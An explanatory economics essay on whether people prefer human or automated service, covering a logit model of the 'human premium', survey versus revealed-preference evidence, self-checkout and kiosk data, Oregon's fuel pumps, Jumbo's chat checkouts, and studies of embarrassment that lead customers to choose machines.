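# Choosing between human and automated service, and what the choices say about AI in caring roles

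## What a choice between a person and a machine can reveal

Machines can now provide many services that once required a person. A shopper can pay a cashier or use a self-checkout, and a patient with a rash can see a doctor or describe it to an AI model. Researchers in economics, psychology and marketing study which option people choose and why, partly because these preferences could affect jobs. If people strongly prefer human service, work such as nursing or therapy could stay largely human even after machines become good at it. A mild preference may give way to a lower price or a shorter wait.

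What people say in surveys seems at first to contradict what they choose. In surveys, large majorities ask for human service. Gartner (2026), a research and advisory firm, found that 87% of 3,566 customers think companies that use generative AI must offer a way to reach a human agent. *85% of Consumers Prefer Interacting with Humans vs. AI Agents*, from Smart Customer Service, gives a similar figure from the research firm Metrigy. Yet many people choose the machine when they face an actual choice.

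About two-thirds of Americans would not want to apply to an employer that uses AI to help make hiring decisions, according to a 2023 Pew Research Center survey cited in *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* (Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt, 2026). But *Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2025) describes an experiment in which many applicants preferred AI. A recruitment firm filling entry-level customer service jobs in the Philippines let one group of applicants choose between a human recruiter and an AI voice agent that interviewed them by phone. Of those who made a choice, 78% picked the AI.

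Both results can be accurate, because the populations and the questions differ. Pew asked about AI that helps decide who gets the job, whereas in the Philippines a human recruiter made every hiring decision and the AI only conducted the interview. The AI could also start sooner, which may have mattered a good deal. We can't tell from the 78% how much human contact appeals to people without separating that appeal from the other differences between the options.

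### Basic terms

A *stated preference* is what people say they would choose, in a survey or in answer to a hypothetical question. A *revealed preference* is what people's actual choices imply they want, given the options, prices and waits they faced. Those circumstances strongly affect what a choice reveals. If a traveller buys from a ticket machine because the queue at the window is long, the choice reflects their attitude to queuing as well as to clerks.

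A stated wish for a human can come from two different kinds of value. *Process value* is the value people place on a human doing the task, apart from the result. *Outcome value* is the value they place on the result, whoever or whatever provides it. Ballard reports in *The State of Customer Experience 2026 Deep Dive #1* that 61% of customers in a survey by Verint, a vendor of customer-service software, preferred human agents, but 69% of that group would switch to self-service that fully resolved their issue. It seems that most of that group wanted a human mainly to get the problem fixed.

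Wang and colleagues tried to separate the two. They showed each of 1,919 US job seekers eight pairs of imaginary hiring systems and asked which system in each pair they would prefer to be evaluated by. The systems varied at random in who made the decision, how many qualified applicants were wrongly rejected, and whether applicants had safeguards such as an appeal. Involving a human in the decision raised the probability that a respondent chose a system by about 27 percentage points. Cutting wrongful rejections from 30% to 10% raised it by about 28 points.

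The human's advantage did not grow as the machine's mistakes became more common, as it should have if respondents wanted a human only to catch those mistakes. It was about 28 points when the system wrongly rejected 10% of qualified applicants and about 24 points when it rejected 30%. This is reasonable evidence that process value exists, at least in what people say. It is weaker evidence of how much they would give up for it, because the choices were hypothetical and respondents gave up nothing for the safeguards. Respondents may also have doubted the error rates they were shown. An average effect of 27 points does not mean that a majority prefers a human, because a few people with strong views can move the average.

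The *human premium* measures process value. It is how much more a person will pay, or how much longer they will wait, to be served by a human when the outcome is the same.

A *caring role* is work in which attention to another person is a large part of the service, such as therapy, nursing, elder care and childcare. The definition depends on the task, not the industry, so billing work at a hospital is not a caring role. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues, 2026) offers some evidence that people treat health differently from errands. It surveyed 289 US adults with prior AI experience about 45 tasks in nine areas of life, and found that they were less willing to automate mental and physical health tasks than travel or communication tasks. They were also reluctant to automate professional tasks, so the reluctance is not specific to care. In the open-ended answers,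 many were happy for AI to do much of a task as long as a person kept oversight or the final say, which is different from wanting a person to do the whole task.

### A simple model of the choice

Economists often describe a choice between two options with what they call a logit model. Suppose a person can have the same service from a human or from a machine. The overall advantage of the human option, D, is

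D = d − b × (price gap) − g × (wait gap)

The price gap is how many dollars more the human costs, and the wait gap is how many minutes longer the human takes. The symbol d stands for the pull of the human when price and wait are equal. It is positive if people lean toward the human and negative if they lean toward the machine. The symbol b is the amount of advantage that each extra dollar removes, and g is the amount that each extra minute removes. The share of people who choose the human is then

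share = 1 / (1 + e^(−D))

where e is the constant 2.718. At D = 0 the share is exactly half. It climbs toward 100% as D grows and falls toward zero as D becomes more negative. The share moves gradually because people differ: the formula allows each person's taste to sit somewhat above or below the common D.

The human premium follows from the first equation. If the waits are equal, the price gap offsets the human's advantage when b times the gap equals d. For a person in the middle of the group, the premium is therefore d/b in dollars. By the same reasoning, it is d/g in minutes.

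Suppose, for example, that 60% of people choose the human when price and wait are equal. Then d = ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.405. If b is 0.1 per dollar, the premium is 0.405/0.1, or about $4. If the human costs $10 more, D falls to 0.405 − 1 = −0.595 and the share choosing the human drops to about 36%. At $20 more, the share is about 17%, even though people's tastes haven't changed.

The table below repeats the calculation for two other invented groups. One has the same 60% majority but cares much less about money. The other starts with an 85% majority.

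| Extra cost of the human | 60% at equal price, b = 0.1 | 60% at equal price, b = 0.02 | 85% at equal price, b = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 60% | 60% | 85% |
| $10 | 36% | 55% | 68% |
| $20 | 17% | 50% | 43% |
| Human premium (d/b) | about $4 | about $20 | about $17 |

The size of the majority is a poor guide to how firm it is. The group with the 60% majority and the low b has a larger premium than the group with the 85% majority. A researcher who observes choices only at equal prices learns d but not b, and so cannot work out the premium. Even at $20 extra, about one person in six in the first column still picks the human, so a group whose typical member has a weak preference can include some people with a strong one.

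Waiting works the same way. If g is 0.05 per minute in the first group, the premium is about eight minutes. When the wait for the human is ten minutes longer and the price is the same, the human's share falls just below half.

The model treats b as fixed, but it is probably lower for richer people, to whom a dollar matters less, so the same taste for human service would produce a larger premium. Economists measure how spending responds to income with the *income elasticity*, the percentage change in spending on something when income rises by one percent. The model also leaves out the effect of past choices. Someone who used a machine last week may use it again because they now know how it works. This is a *habit effect*, the part of a repeated choice caused by the earlier choice rather than by a lasting taste.

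### What a clean test needs

To measure d from real behaviour, a researcher needs a setting that offers both a human and a machine at the same price, quality and waiting time. The user has to know which is which and make the choice themselves. Real settings rarely meet all of these conditions, and each unmet condition causes a different kind of error.

The most basic condition is that both options are available. A shop that closes its staffed tills will record every sale at a self-checkout. That figure measures *adoption*, the share of a service that AI or robots provide, whatever users would have preferred. It gives no information about d. Keeping a single till open creates a subtler problem. The queue there lengthens, and some customers who would rather have a cashier use the machine instead. In the model, the wait gap has grown while d has stayed the same.

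Jabarian and Henkel's result is hard to interpret mainly because applicants waited less time for the AI than for a human interviewer. The AI was available around the clock and could interview applicants right after the invitation. Jabarian and Henkel suggest that convenience may be a primary reason for its popularity. Among people who applied remotely and went on to start a job, the average time from application to interview was 0.56 days with the AI and 1.93 days with a human, although the medians were closer, at 0.32 and 0.51 days.

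In the model, if 22% choose the human, D is about −1.27. That would fit a group with no preference either way (d = 0) if the longer wait subtracts 1.27. It would fit the mildly pro-human group from the invented example (d = 0.405) equally well if the wait subtracts 1.67. A partial clue to the applicants' preference is that the AI's share was 82% among remote applicants but 69% among those who walked into a recruitment site, where an immediate start was presumably less attractive. The two groups may differ in other ways, but 69% is still high enough to make a strong general preference for human recruiters hard to believe.

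Differences in quality can make these choices hard to interpret. When a machine is worse than a person, people who refuse it may only want a service that works. A caller's demand for an agent after a phone menu has misheard her three times reveals little about process value. Even in Jabarian and Henkel's fairly successful deployment, the AI had technical difficulties in 7% of interviews. When the machine is better, people may choose it for its quality, and an observer may mistake that for indifference to people.

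An experiment in *Creative destruction* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) addresses this problem. People created small computer games with an AI coding agent, and an AI also designed games with no human input. Buyers tried a game and then stated the most they would pay, up to a dollar, to play it for at least a minute instead of a basic version. They then faced a randomly drawn price. Buyers whose maximum was above that price paid it and played the game, while the others paid nothing and played the basic version. Buyers had no reason to overstate or understate their maximum, because it could not affect the price.

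In the first of the three studies, buyers would pay an average of 47 cents for the AI's games and 37 cents for those that people had designed. The experiment also varied whether buyers knew who had designed each game. Across the studies, buyers who did not know valued the AI's games at 6.8 cents more, and buyers who did know valued them at 6.0 cents more. The difference between those two figures is too small to distinguish from chance. Buyers apparently preferred the AI's games because they were better, not because an AI had designed them. The *label effect*, meaning the change in how people judge or use identical service when told it comes from an AI and not a human, was close to zero.

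The experiment also illustrates why the user must know the source. Buyers who saw no label put the chance of a human designer at about 59% for the AI's games and 58% for the human ones. They could not tell the two apart, so they could not have acted on any preference for human work. Buyers who saw the label remembered it correctly for about 93% of games.

This is close to a clean test, with real though small payments, but of a product rather than a service. The buyer never met the designer and received no attention from them. The designers of the "human" games also worked with an AI, so the study compared some human involvement with none. Conlon and Schwardmann note that familiarity between producers and consumers might activate a preference that a label does not. Their result is evidence against a general premium for anything with a human behind it, but it is much weaker evidence about whether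 a patient wants a nurse in the room.

The remaining condition, that the user makes the choice, is often not met in the services where care matters most. An employer can replace a counselling line with an app, and an insurer can pay for a chatbot but not a therapist. Use of the app or chatbot then rises because of the employer's or insurer's decision. Similarly, in the Philippines experiment, only about a fifth of the 67,056 randomised applicants could choose their interviewer, and the firm assigned one to the rest. Jabarian and Henkel report that 5% of applicants ended the interview because they would not speak to an AI. The other 95% were not necessarily content with it, since they needed the interview to get the job. In Wang and colleagues' survey, 7.8% of respondents doubted that AI hiring was legitimate but still intended to apply to employers that use it.

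Even a free choice can reflect something other than taste. Chicago Booth's *The Hidden Cost of Choice in AI Hiring* describes a follow-up analysis of the same experiment, in which applicants strategically choose the interviewer they expect to appear stronger with. Consistent with this, applicants who picked the AI scored lower on average on the language test (3.14 out of 6) than those who picked a human (3.37). So an applicant might choose the AI despite disliking talking to a machine.

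### Why surveys overstate what people will pay

A survey can satisfy many of these conditions on paper by telling respondents that price, quality and wait are equal, but it usually cannot make them pay for what they choose. Researchers call the resulting gap between hypothetical and real answers *hypothetical bias*. Many of the definitions collected in *Hypothetical bias in stated choice experiments* (2021) center on the absence of a real commitment.

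In *Accurately measuring willingness to pay for consumer goods*, Schmidt and Bijmolt (2020) combined 77 studies that measured both hypothetical and real willingness to pay, the maximum price at which a consumer would still buy. On average, the hypothetical figure was 21% higher, which is one of the better-established estimates of the gap.

Part of the explanation is that survey respondents don't have to stay within a budget. A respondent can say that she would pay an extra $200 a month for a human carer without deciding what to give up for it. This matters more for expensive products, because she may name a sum she does not have. Consistent with this, Schmidt and Bijmolt found a larger gap for higher-value products, and also for specialty goods, which take more effort to search for and compare. Professional care is expensive and hard to judge in advance, so a 21% correction may be too small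 for it, although the analysis covered consumer goods and did not test this.

The way researchers ask also affects their estimates of what people would pay. Schmidt and Bijmolt found that indirect methods, in which respondents choose among several products and the researcher infers what they would pay, overstated real payments by about 10 percentage points more than asking people for a figure. Many marketing scholars recommend indirect methods on the grounds that they resemble shopping.

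Other estimates of the gap are far larger, so no single correction factor is safe to apply everywhere. *The criterion validity of willingness to pay methods*, a systematic review of 159 comparisons in 50 papers, reports that hypothetical willingness to pay is 3.2 times the real amount on average.

The choice of correction makes a large difference to a recent estimate of the demand for AI. In *LifeVal*, a paper from OpenAI, Yang, Proehl and colleagues (2026) asked more than 3,800 US consumers to imagine a perfect digital assistant and state the most they would have paid for its help with various activities during 2025. The answers imply a national total of about $1.7 trillion a year. Each respondent considered 30 activities, so sums that were plausible individually could easily add up to more than she could afford. Reducing the figure by Schmidt and Bijmolt's average would leave about $1.4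 trillion, while the larger ratio would leave about $0.5 trillion. Neither ratio was estimated for a product that does not exist yet, and Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their weights rest on survey answers rather than long-term behaviour. Hypothetical bias can inflate the apparent demand for a machine as well as for a person.

Hypothetical bias is probably not the main reason that surveys and choices disagree about human service. In the invented example, a 21% overstatement would raise a premium of $4.05 to $4.90, a small error compared with the effect of a $10 price difference. The larger problem is that survey questions about whether people prefer a human often leave out price and wait, so the answers give at best the direction of d. Gartner's question reveals even less about which option people would use, since a customer can insist on having a human available and still start with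 the chatbot.

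## Self-checkout, kiosks and other self-service

Shops, banks and petrol stations have offered customers a person and a machine side by side for decades. Customers' choices between the two are useful evidence of revealed preferences, but they are hard to interpret because the machine usually does only part of the employee's job. At a self-checkout, the customer finds the barcodes, scans the goods and packs them, which a cashier might otherwise do. *Pseudo-Automation* (2024), an interview study with current and former cashiers, argues that self-service machines shift these tasks to unpaid customers rather than automating them.

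A shopper who goes to a cashier may therefore want human contact, or may simply want someone else to do the scanning. The logit model needs an extra term to allow for this:

D = d − b × (price gap) − g × (wait gap) + k × (effort saved)

Effort saved is the work that the employee does for the customer, and k is how much the customer minds doing it herself. Shops normally charge the same at both kinds of till, so the price term drops out. Someone who doesn't value human contact (d = 0) may still choose the cashier every week because she dislikes scanning. She might be happy with an AI that did the whole job, so refusals of self-checkout probably overstate people's reluctance to be served by machines.

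### A shopper's choice at the till

In *Empirical Analysis on Comparison between Self-checkout and Regular Staffed-checkout lanes*, Kwak (2020) analysed records of 163,268 transactions from a large supermarket in southern Poland, covering about six weeks in December 2017 and early 2019. A transaction took about 23 seconds plus 2.2 seconds per item at a staffed till, and about 34 seconds plus 7.3 seconds per item at a self-checkout. These times run from the first scan to payment, so they leave out queuing and some of the packing.

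Suppose a shopper has six items, the median at the self-checkouts. Scanning and paying would take her about 36 seconds with a cashier and 78 seconds at a machine, so the cashier is clearly faster if nobody is queuing. Now suppose a machine is free but one customer with 12 items, the median at the staffed tills, is ahead of her in the cashier's lane. That customer needs about 50 seconds, so the shopper would finish after 86 seconds with the cashier, and the machine would be slightly faster.

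With 18 items, checkout takes about 63 seconds with the cashier and about 165 at the machine. Even behind two 12-item customers in the cashier's line, the shopper would finish slightly sooner than at the machine, and she wouldn't have to do any scanning.

Self-checkouts can save customers time even when each transaction takes longer than at a staffed till, because several machines can serve one queue. The Polish store had six self-checkouts, where an average transaction took about 100 seconds, compared with 62 seconds at a staffed till. If all six are busy and share a single queue, a machine becomes free roughly every 17 seconds, while a staffed till with its own queue becomes free about every 62 seconds.

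Actual choices in the store fit this arithmetic. About half of customers with a single item used a self-checkout, compared with 25% of those with 13 items and fewer than 20% of those with more than 20. Baskets averaged 9 items at the machines and 18 at the staffed tills. The time and effort that a cashier saves grow with the number of items, but a taste for talking to cashiers would not obviously do so.

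The cashier and the machine are most nearly equal for shoppers with one item, since the cashier saves them only about 16 seconds and very little work. Their even split would suggest that d is near zero, but Kwak's data do not include queues, and a shopper with one item often has to wait behind someone with a full trolley to reach a cashier. Some who used the machine would probably have chosen the cashier if the waits had been equal, so d could well be mildly positive.

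Shoppers' choice of checkout also depends on what they are buying. The University of Illinois' *Consumers prefer self-checkout when buying stigmatized products, study shows* describes research by Cardinali, Lusher, Taylor and Villas-Boas on a grocery chain around Washington, D.C. Shoppers there tended to take fresh produce, flowers and bulky dog food to a cashier, who could help with them, and were more likely to use self-checkout for embarrassing purchases.

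Shoppers may also misjudge how long each option takes. About two-thirds of customers choose self-checkout because they expect it to be quickest, according to Drug Store News' *Self checkout checkup*. In the Washington-area chain, however, cashier transactions were 100 seconds shorter on average. Taylor suggests time at the machine seems to pass faster because the customer does the work. A researcher who put only the measured transaction times into the model might conclude that these shoppers disliked cashiers, even if they had misjudged the time or wanted to avoid a queue.

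### How many shoppers use the machines

Industry bodies have published more recent figures than the two academic studies. FMI, the trade body for US food retailers, regularly surveys grocers. Fortune (2023) reported FMI's figure for 2021, and *Stats and Facts from FMI's Signature Operations Benchmarking Report* (Markenson, 2026) gives the latest. ECR Retail Loss, an industry research group, commissioned the University of Leicester to study 39 retailers with a combined turnover of €1 trillion.

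| Where and when | Share at self-checkout | Share of what | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51 stores around Washington, D.C., 2008–2011 | 19% | Items, afternoons only | University of Illinois |
| One Polish supermarket, 2017 and 2019 | 25% | Transactions | Kwak |
| US grocers, 2021 | 30% | Transactions | Fortune |
| US grocers, 2026 report | About 33% | Transactions | Markenson |
| International retailers, 2026 report | 54% | Transactions in stores that have self-checkout | University of Leicester |

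These shares are not directly comparable. Self-checkout baskets are small, so the machines' share of items is lower than their share of transactions. In Kwak's data, the machines handled 25% of transactions but about 14% of items and 14% of sales. The 19% of items in the Washington area may therefore reflect heavier use than the 25% of transactions in Poland.

The FMI figures suggest that self-checkout's growth in the US has slowed considerably. Its share almost doubled between 2018 and 2021 but has risen by only a few points since, and about 60% of transactions still go through regular cashier lanes. Other counts of self-checkout are much higher. Knowledge at Wharton's *Is Self-checkout a Failed Experiment?* cites a study that put it at 55% of grocery transactions in 2022. FMI's figure is still only a third four years later, so growth can't explain the gap. The two sources probably cover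 different sets of stores.

The University of Leicester's 54% figure doesn't establish its conclusion that self-checkout is now customers' preferred way to pay. The trade magazine Convenience Store reports that the figure covers only stores that have the machines, at retailers that shared their data. More importantly, retailers decide how many tills to staff. Toronto Metropolitan University (2026) relays a report from the UFCW, a union that represents grocery workers, that some companies deliberately understaff their tills and have employees redirect customers to the machines. The union has an interest in protecting cashiers' jobs, but if its account is right, the 54% partly measures adoption rather than preference. Drug Store News also reports that many customers feel self-checkout is their only choice even where staffed tills exist.

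Still, shoppers don't always say they prefer staff. In a survey reported by The Grocer, a British trade magazine, 54% of shoppers preferred self-checkout for groceries, 30% preferred staffed tills and 16% had no preference. About two-thirds thought their regular supermarket had the right number of machines. The preference for self-checkout is very different from Gartner's result for customer service. Paying for groceries is routine and a cashier is usually nearby if something goes wrong, whereas a customer who contacts a company often has a problem to solve.

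### Whether self-service changes what people buy

An ordering kiosk lets a restaurant customer enter an order on a screen instead of giving it to an employee. The screen can suggest extras with every order, and customers can read the menu for longer without an employee waiting for them. Both could lead people to spend more, but a larger average order at the kiosk would not prove that they do, because groups and very hungry people might be more likely to use the kiosk.

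Supermarket figures illustrate the problem. Armstrong, of City St George's, University of London, describes a study of shopping trolleys with tablets attached, covering 12,418 shopping sessions over a month at a German supermarket chain. Shoppers who used the technology, in 9,422 of those sessions, spent 32% more on average and bought 25% more items than those who didn't. In the Polish supermarket Kwak studied, by contrast, self-checkout customers spent about 48% less than customers at staffed tills.

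People who plan a big shop have more reason to take a trolley with a tablet and less reason to scan everything themselves at the end, so it would be a mistake to conclude that tablets raise spending and self-checkouts halve it. Drexel University's *Does Self-Checkout Impact Grocery Store Loyalty?* reports greater loyalty among customers who use regular checkouts, but the checkouts may not be the cause. Customers who do their main weekly shop at a store may be both more loyal to it and more likely to need a cashier.

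A restaurant could properly measure how its kiosks affect sales by switching them on and off on randomly chosen days and comparing total sales. The comparison would not show whether customers like ordering from a kiosk.

### Retailers that went back to cashiers

Several well-known retailers have removed or restricted self-checkout, and they have reasons to do so besides customer preference. The University of Leicester study found that store losses rose by 22% on average in the first year after self-checkout was introduced, through a mixture of theft and honest mistakes. Commentators sometimes treat the removals as proof that customers want human cashiers, but removing the machines to stop these losses is not evidence of what customers prefer.

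The clearest case of this is the discount chain Dollar General, which had self-checkout in more than 14,000 stores and removed or limited it in 12,000 of them, according to Grocery Dive. *Dollar General CFO says shoplifting problem is 'well in our control'* (Estrada, 2025) describes how the company used AI to analyse hundreds of thousands of self-checkout purchases and find the stores with the most theft and mis-scanned items. A year later, the company reported that its rate of stock losses had fallen by 0.68 percentage points.

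Dollar General's chief executive, Todd Vasos, also said that customers wanted more personal engagement (Fortune, 2024). They may have, but the company planned to keep self-checkout mostly in busy stores with low losses, which suggests that customers' preferences were not the main reason for removing it elsewhere.

Booths, a supermarket chain in northern England, offers somewhat better evidence. It removed self-checkouts from all but two of its 28 stores, according to *A grocery chain is removing self-checkout after realizing executives hate it* (Mollman, 2023). Managing director Nigel Murray said customers had called the machines slow, unreliable and impersonal. Only the last complaint concerns process value. Murray also said that customers struggled to identify loose fruit and bakery goods on the screen, and that staff had to check the age of anyone buying alcohol. A better machine could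 fix much of this. He later described a fall in theft as a "happy consequence" of the change in The Grocer's *Booths has less shrinkage and 'faster' service since ditching self-checkouts*, so theft was apparently not the motive.

Even so, the company made the decision, which left customers in most stores without a choice. Mollman also mentions a petition with more than 243,000 signatures that asked Tesco, a much larger chain, to stop replacing people with machines. Signing it took little effort, so the signatures are weak evidence of how long those people would queue for a cashier.

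Target kept both self-checkout and staffed lanes, but in March 2024 it limited self-checkout at most of its nearly 2,000 US stores to customers with ten items or fewer. Target (2025) says that it also opened more staffed lanes. Target's *Express Self-Checkout is Getting Guests on Their Way Sooner* (2024), a fact sheet that the company updated a year later, reports that a greater share of customers now choose a staffed lane, but gives no figure. The item limit alone would have produced such a shift, because customers with full carts could no longer use the machines. The extra lanes presumably also shortened the wait for a cashier.

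Retailers' investment plans are also hard to interpret. TechSpot's *Retailers are pulling back from self-checkout after years of theft* (2026) reports that 36% of 340 retail operators planned to invest in self-checkout in 2026, down seven percentage points from 2025. The figures come from a survey by Toast, which sells payment systems. Some retailers may be worried about theft, and others may already have all the machines they need.

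Theft probably does not explain why Starbucks reversed course on automation. According to the economist Alex Imas in *What will be scarce?*, the company automated more and more of its coffee-making, decided this was a mistake, and is now rolling automation back and hiring more baristas per store. Its chief executive, Brian Niccol, said that handwritten notes on cups, ceramic cups and better seats had led more customers to stay in the cafés.

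This is some evidence that hospitality attracts customers, but Starbucks changed several things at once. Customers may come back for comfortable chairs, and extra baristas can shorten the queue, which would please even customers who never speak to them. To isolate the value of human contact, the company would have to vary how much baristas talk to customers while keeping the waits and furniture the same.

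### Choices at equal prices

Oregon has come closer to a fair test. The state began requiring attendants to pump drivers' fuel in 1951 and still did so in most places until 2023. Under the new rules, set out in the State of Oregon's *Self-Serve Fueling*, stations in 16 counties can offer self-service at up to half of their pumps. They must staff the rest and charge the same price at both kinds. A driver who wants an attendant therefore pays nothing extra, though it may take longer.

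Nobody appears to have published a count of how many drivers choose each kind of pump, and the available numbers are attendants' impressions. In the first week of self-service, one attendant said that nine out of ten customers still preferred to have their fuel pumped, and another thought that 10% or 15% insisted on doing it themselves (Sloan, 2023, *Local gas stations, customers mostly positive about new self-serve pumps*). A month after the change, a station owner in Bend said that few customers wanted to serve themselves (KTVZ, *'We're here to help'*).

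Those estimates suggest that a large majority preferred the attendant at equal prices, but they date from a time when many Oregonians had little practice pumping gas. Attendants interviewed for *How Many Oregonians Does It Take to Fill a Tank?* (Trueherz, 2024) described customers who did not know which buttons to press and one who sprayed fuel inside her car.

One of those attendants, Matt Miguel, noticed that everybody wanted to pump their own fuel when it was very hot, rather than wait in the car, but nobody did when it rained hard. Drivers' feelings about attendants presumably don't change with the weather, so comfort must explain much of the choice. Miguel also noticed that older and disabled drivers were more likely to wait for service, probably because pumping fuel is harder for them.

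Polls about Oregon's ban on self-service gas don't show how many drivers would fill their own cars, because people can support having the choice and still use an attendant. Kiosk Marketplace's *Drivers prefer the familiar when it comes to self-service gas* (2012) reported that 63% of Oregon drivers supported the ban. Jefferson Public Radio (2023) cited a different poll in which 63% of people supported the idea of self-service. Opinion may have reversed, but the pollsters and questions differed. In neighbouring Washington, where drivers could already choose, only a third favoured compulsory full service in 2012.

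Slow checkouts could provide a cleaner measure of how much customers value conversation. The Dutch supermarket chain Jumbo opened its first *Kletskassa*, or chat checkout, in Vlijmen in the summer of 2019 and aimed to have them in 200 stores by 2023, according to De Eerstelijns (2023). Retail Insight Network's *How a Dutch supermarket turned checkout lanes into social spaces* explains that cashiers at these lanes work more slowly so that they can talk to customers. Groceries cost the same at every till, so a customer who chooses a chat checkout when a faster one is available gives up time for the conversation.

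There is also no usable figure for the share of customers who choose chat checkouts. Jumbo has publicised how many it has, but not how many customers use them. *Kletskassa slaat aan* (Van Rompaey, 2022) reported that the first one in Flanders had been a success and that Jumbo was opening two more, but gave no usage numbers. In Britain, the supermarket chain Morrisons introduced similar "Talking Tills" for four days in December 2025 (RTIH, *Morrisons opts for slow checkouts*, 2025). Both chains presented the lanes as a way to reduce loneliness, so they might keep a lane open even if only a few customers wanted it.

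Jumbo could count how many customers join the chat lane when an ordinary lane beside it is empty, to learn how many value a conversation enough to wait for it. This would not directly measure the choice between a person and a machine, since the ordinary lane also has a cashier. The people who use chat lanes may also have more free time than most, in which case even a long wait would bother them little.

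### Waiters, bank tellers and the problem with job counts

In EIG's *AI and the Economics of the Human Touch*, Adam Ozimek looks at employment instead of individual choices. He argues that many jobs have survived automation because customers value human service. Waiters are one of his main examples. In 2013, the company Ziosk introduced tablets in 125 Chili's restaurants that let diners order and pay at the table, and thousands of restaurants now have them. The US still has 1.9 million waiters, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics expects their number to fall by only 1% over the next decade.

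The 1.9 million figure comes from a survey of individuals, while a survey of employers found 2.3 million jobs waiting tables in 2024. Ozimek explains that a person with two such jobs counts once in the first survey and twice in the second. The surveys differ by about 400,000, many times the forecast decline of roughly 20,000.

A more serious problem is that tablets automate only ordering and payment. They can't carry plates or clear tables, though Ozimek writes that the waiter's job has on paper been fully automated for over a decade. He points out that the restaurant chain Olive Garden provides both tablets and waiters, and takes this as a strong signal that waiters add value beyond what the tablet does. They clearly do, but part of that value is bringing the food, and even diners who would happily never speak to a waiter need someone to do that.

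Job numbers also depend on how much people buy. Suppose every diner once ordered from a waiter, and 20% now order from a tablet and collect their own food. If the number of restaurant meals rises by 25%, restaurants need as many waiters as before (1.25 × 0.8 = 1).

Ozimek notes that self-checkout has failed to replace 3.2 million US cashiers, but some of them now work at the self-checkouts. The cashiers interviewed for *Pseudo-Automation* had to deal with several customers at once there and spent more of their time on problems. Employment figures count their jobs as human service, although their customers chose a machine or had no alternative.

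Bank tellers are the classic example. US banks began installing cash machines around 1970, but teller employment grew over the following decades. The machines reduced the number of tellers each branch needed, which made branches cheaper to run, and banks opened more of them. Teller numbers later fell as customers moved to online and mobile banking. An economist who looked only at employment in the 1990s might have wrongly concluded that customers insisted on dealing with a person, when many already got their cash from a machine.

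## When customers would rather not deal with a person

The shoppers around Washington, D.C., who took embarrassing purchases to a self-checkout probably cared less about saving time than about what a cashier would think. People tend to assume that a machine won't form an opinion of them, recognise them next week, or treat them worse because of their sex or accent, as a cashier can.

In the logit model, these worries lower d, a customer's preference for the human when price and wait are equal. If they outweigh everything she likes about being served by a person, d falls below zero and the human premium becomes negative, meaning she would pay extra or wait longer to get the machine.

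A customer's beliefs about a machine can make her less embarrassed even if they are wrong. The interviews in *Service robots, agency and embarrassing service encounters* suggest that people feel less embarrassed with robots partly because they see them as having less agency, or less ability to form opinions and intentions. According to The Conversation, some interviewees also liked knowing that they could never run into a robotic assistant on the street after an embarrassing purchase. A machine that stores every order may hold far more information than a cashier remembers, but these interviewees were worried about meeting someone who knew what they had bought.

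### Buying without having to ask

Goldfarb, McDevitt and colleagues (2015), in *The Effect of Social Interaction on Economic Transactions*, used two natural settings to study how purchases change when customers no longer have to say what they want. The first was Systembolaget, Sweden's state alcohol monopoly, where customers used to order from a clerk, who fetched the bottles from a storeroom. As an experiment, Systembolaget paired 14 towns by population, economy and alcohol sales, and randomly chose one town's store from each pair. It converted these seven stores to self-service between 1991 and 1995, keeping prices and product ranges the same.

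A customer who is unsure how to say "Amontillado" may order something else to avoid looking ignorant. Goldfarb and colleagues counted a product as hard to pronounce if the store's menu gave a phonetic spelling. The average share of sales from these products rose from 20.2% to 21.6% in the converted stores and fell from 22.6% to 21.9% in the stores that kept the counter, a relative gain of about two percentage points for the converted stores. After adjusting for how concentrated sales were on a few products, Goldfarb and colleagues estimated the increase at 1.7 points, or about 8% of the original share.

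Total sales rose by about 20%, but that is weak evidence of embarrassment, because self-service also lets people browse and buy on impulse. Browsing could also explain part of the shift toward difficult names, since customers may have noticed unfamiliar foreign bottles on the shelf. The shift remained when Goldfarb and colleagues left out French products, which account for about a third of the difficult names. It was absent among products that had already been popular for years. They take this as a sign that pronunciation matters less once customers have learned a name, but popular bottles also have less to gain from being seen on a shelf.

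Their other setting was a pizza delivery restaurant that added online ordering in January 2009. The data cover 160,168 orders from mid-2007 to the end of 2011. The main analysis compares phone and web orders within each of 2,030 households that had ordered at least ten times and had bought both before and after the website opened.

The average item ordered on the web had 0.39 more instructions, an increase of about 15%. A large pizza counts as one instruction, and each topping adds another. The average item also had 52 more calories, an increase of about 3%. Customers were more likely to ask for double toppings, and double and triple portions of bacon increased more than ten times as much as those of vegetables.

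Goldfarb and colleagues infer embarrassment mainly by ruling out other explanations. The website had no search function or recommendations, and "double bacon" is as easy to say as to click. If the site had made ordering easier, people should also have ordered more items, but web orders contained slightly fewer. Customers whose earlier phone orders had needed corrections were no more likely to switch to the web, so fear of mistakes was probably not the main reason.

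The pizza evidence is weaker than the alcohol evidence because nobody randomly assigned orders to the phone or the web. The restaurant identified households rather than individuals, so a teenager may have ordered online and a parent by phone. Goldfarb and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot definitively attribute the changes to embarrassment. In the alcohol stores, they could not separate embarrassment from a fear of being misunderstood.

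Customers in both settings avoided having to say their order to someone, but a cashier still saw the bottle and a driver still delivered the pizza. The results also don't establish that most customers had a negative human premium. Only about 9% of the pizza restaurant's orders came through the website after it opened, although some customers may not have known about it or may have phoned out of habit.

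### Robots and embarrassing errands

In *Robots do not judge*, Holthöwer and van Doorn (2022) let 98 students choose directly between a robot and a human server. They showed each student either three embarrassing products (a chlamydia self-test, a sex toy and haemorrhoid cream) or three ordinary ones, such as hand cream. Students shown the embarrassing products then had to collect a free sample of the one they had ranked most embarrassing, while the others had to collect the one they had ranked least embarrassing. They could go to a robot in one room or a human in another, and they expected to have to name the product aloud.

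For the embarrassing products, 75% of the students chose the robot, compared with 32% for the ordinary ones. The experiment meets most of the conditions for a clean test, since both options were free and available and the students knew which was which. In the model, d was about 0.75 for the ordinary products, because ln(0.68/0.32) = 0.75, and about −1.10 for the embarrassing ones. With b at 0.1 per dollar, as in the earlier invented example, the human premium would fall from about $7.50 to about −$11. The dollar amounts are only illustrative because the experiment did not vary the price, but the change of sign comes from real choices.

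Some details probably exaggerated the effect. The human was a student assistant, whom participants might have met again on campus. The assistant was also told to speak in a monotone with a neutral expression, and a kind pharmacist might have put participants more at ease. Participants were running an errand for the researchers and did not need the cream or the test.

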